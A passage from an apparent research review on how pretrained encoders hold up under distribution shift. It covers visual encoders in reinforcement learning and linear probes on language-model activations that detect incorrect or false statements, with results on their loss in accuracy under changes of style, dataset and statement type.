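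Fine-tuning cannot explain the reversal, because frozen DINOv2 was also robust in the 2025 tests, but it does affect the size of the benefit. Under the hardest shift in each task, partially fine-tuned encoders outperformed frozen ones in three of four comparisons. Full fine-tuning removed most of the advantage, and those policies failed with the new table texture and in the harshest weather. The fully fine-tuned encoders also did very badly at classifying ImageNet photographs, a sign that they had lost much of what they learned in pretraining. Model size is also an unlikely explanation. The pretrained encoders have 21 and 88 million parameters and the scratch-trained one has 5 million, but full fine-tuning removed most of the advantage without making the encoders smaller.

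Another study's results on learning speed conflict with those of both earlier studies. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, put a pretrained encoder into DreamerV3 and fine-tuned only its last layer. After 100,000 steps, the average score on three control tasks was 837, compared with 459 for ordinary DreamerV3. After a million steps on 16 tasks, the averages were closer, at 828 and 803. These tasks had no held-out visual changes, so the scores do not measure robustness.

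The difference between seen and unseen shifts may explain the dispute. The encoder trained from scratch had not been trained on dark wood or roads at night, but both are common in photographs, so CLIP and DINOv2 had probably trained on similar images. In the experiments by Schneider and colleagues, the scratch-trained encoder had trained on the kinds of variation used in the tests, so pretraining had less to add. However, nobody has checked the pretraining data for these conditions, and the test images were simulated.

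Neither study ran the retraining test, so it is uncertain which part of the scratch-trained system failed. Jones and colleagues plotted the internal states of their agents and found that familiar and shifted scenes formed separate clusters with the scratch-trained encoder but overlapped with frozen encoders. Separate clusters show that the representation changed, but the object's position may still be recoverable from it. Researchers could run a version of the test with less compute by freezing the encoder, training small predictors of the object's position and the reward on scenes with both table textures, and measuring their errors on new scenes of each kind. Reward is included because Schneider and colleagues found that agents with larger errors in predicting it performed worse (a correlation of −0.66). For errors in predicting the next state, the correlation was only −0.22 and not statistically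 significant.

### Classifiers on a language model's activations

Researchers face the same question when they train a classifier on a language model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text), for example to detect false statements. The language model is then the frozen encoder.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained linear classifiers to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones, using four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Another model rewrote each of 500 exam questions, with a right and a wrong answer, as a textbook passage, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual message. The classifiers were trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a correct answer ranks above an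 incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Change from the training text | Average loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the classifiers depend partly on the structure of the dataset, not only on medical knowledge. The loss for writing style may be slightly too small compared with the loss for new exam collections, because they used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style but kept one layer fixed for the new collections. These losses measure how well a fixed classifier transfers, not whether the activations for MedMCQA questions contain less information about correctness. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives the same warning about classifiers that fail on reformatted text.

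Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, negation, unusual word order or translation, then retrained and tested the classifiers on the altered text. On one set of simple statements, AUROC was at least 0.96 for the original wording and fell as the language model predicted the text less well. They used poor prediction as a measure of how unfamiliar the text was. For one family of models with public training data, this measure agreed closely with how often the phrases occurred in those data.

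The fall suggests a larger representation error, as with CLIP and sketches. Part of the fall may have another cause, since a typo in a name or a bad translation can remove information before the text reaches the model. Having people judge the same altered statements could measure that part.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a downstream failure in classifiers trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations. Classifiers scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on, but one trained on a particular form of lying scored about 0.28 on other types. This is well below chance, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A single classifier trained on all the types did well on each. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that one linear classifier could use, and the narrower classifier failed because of its training data.
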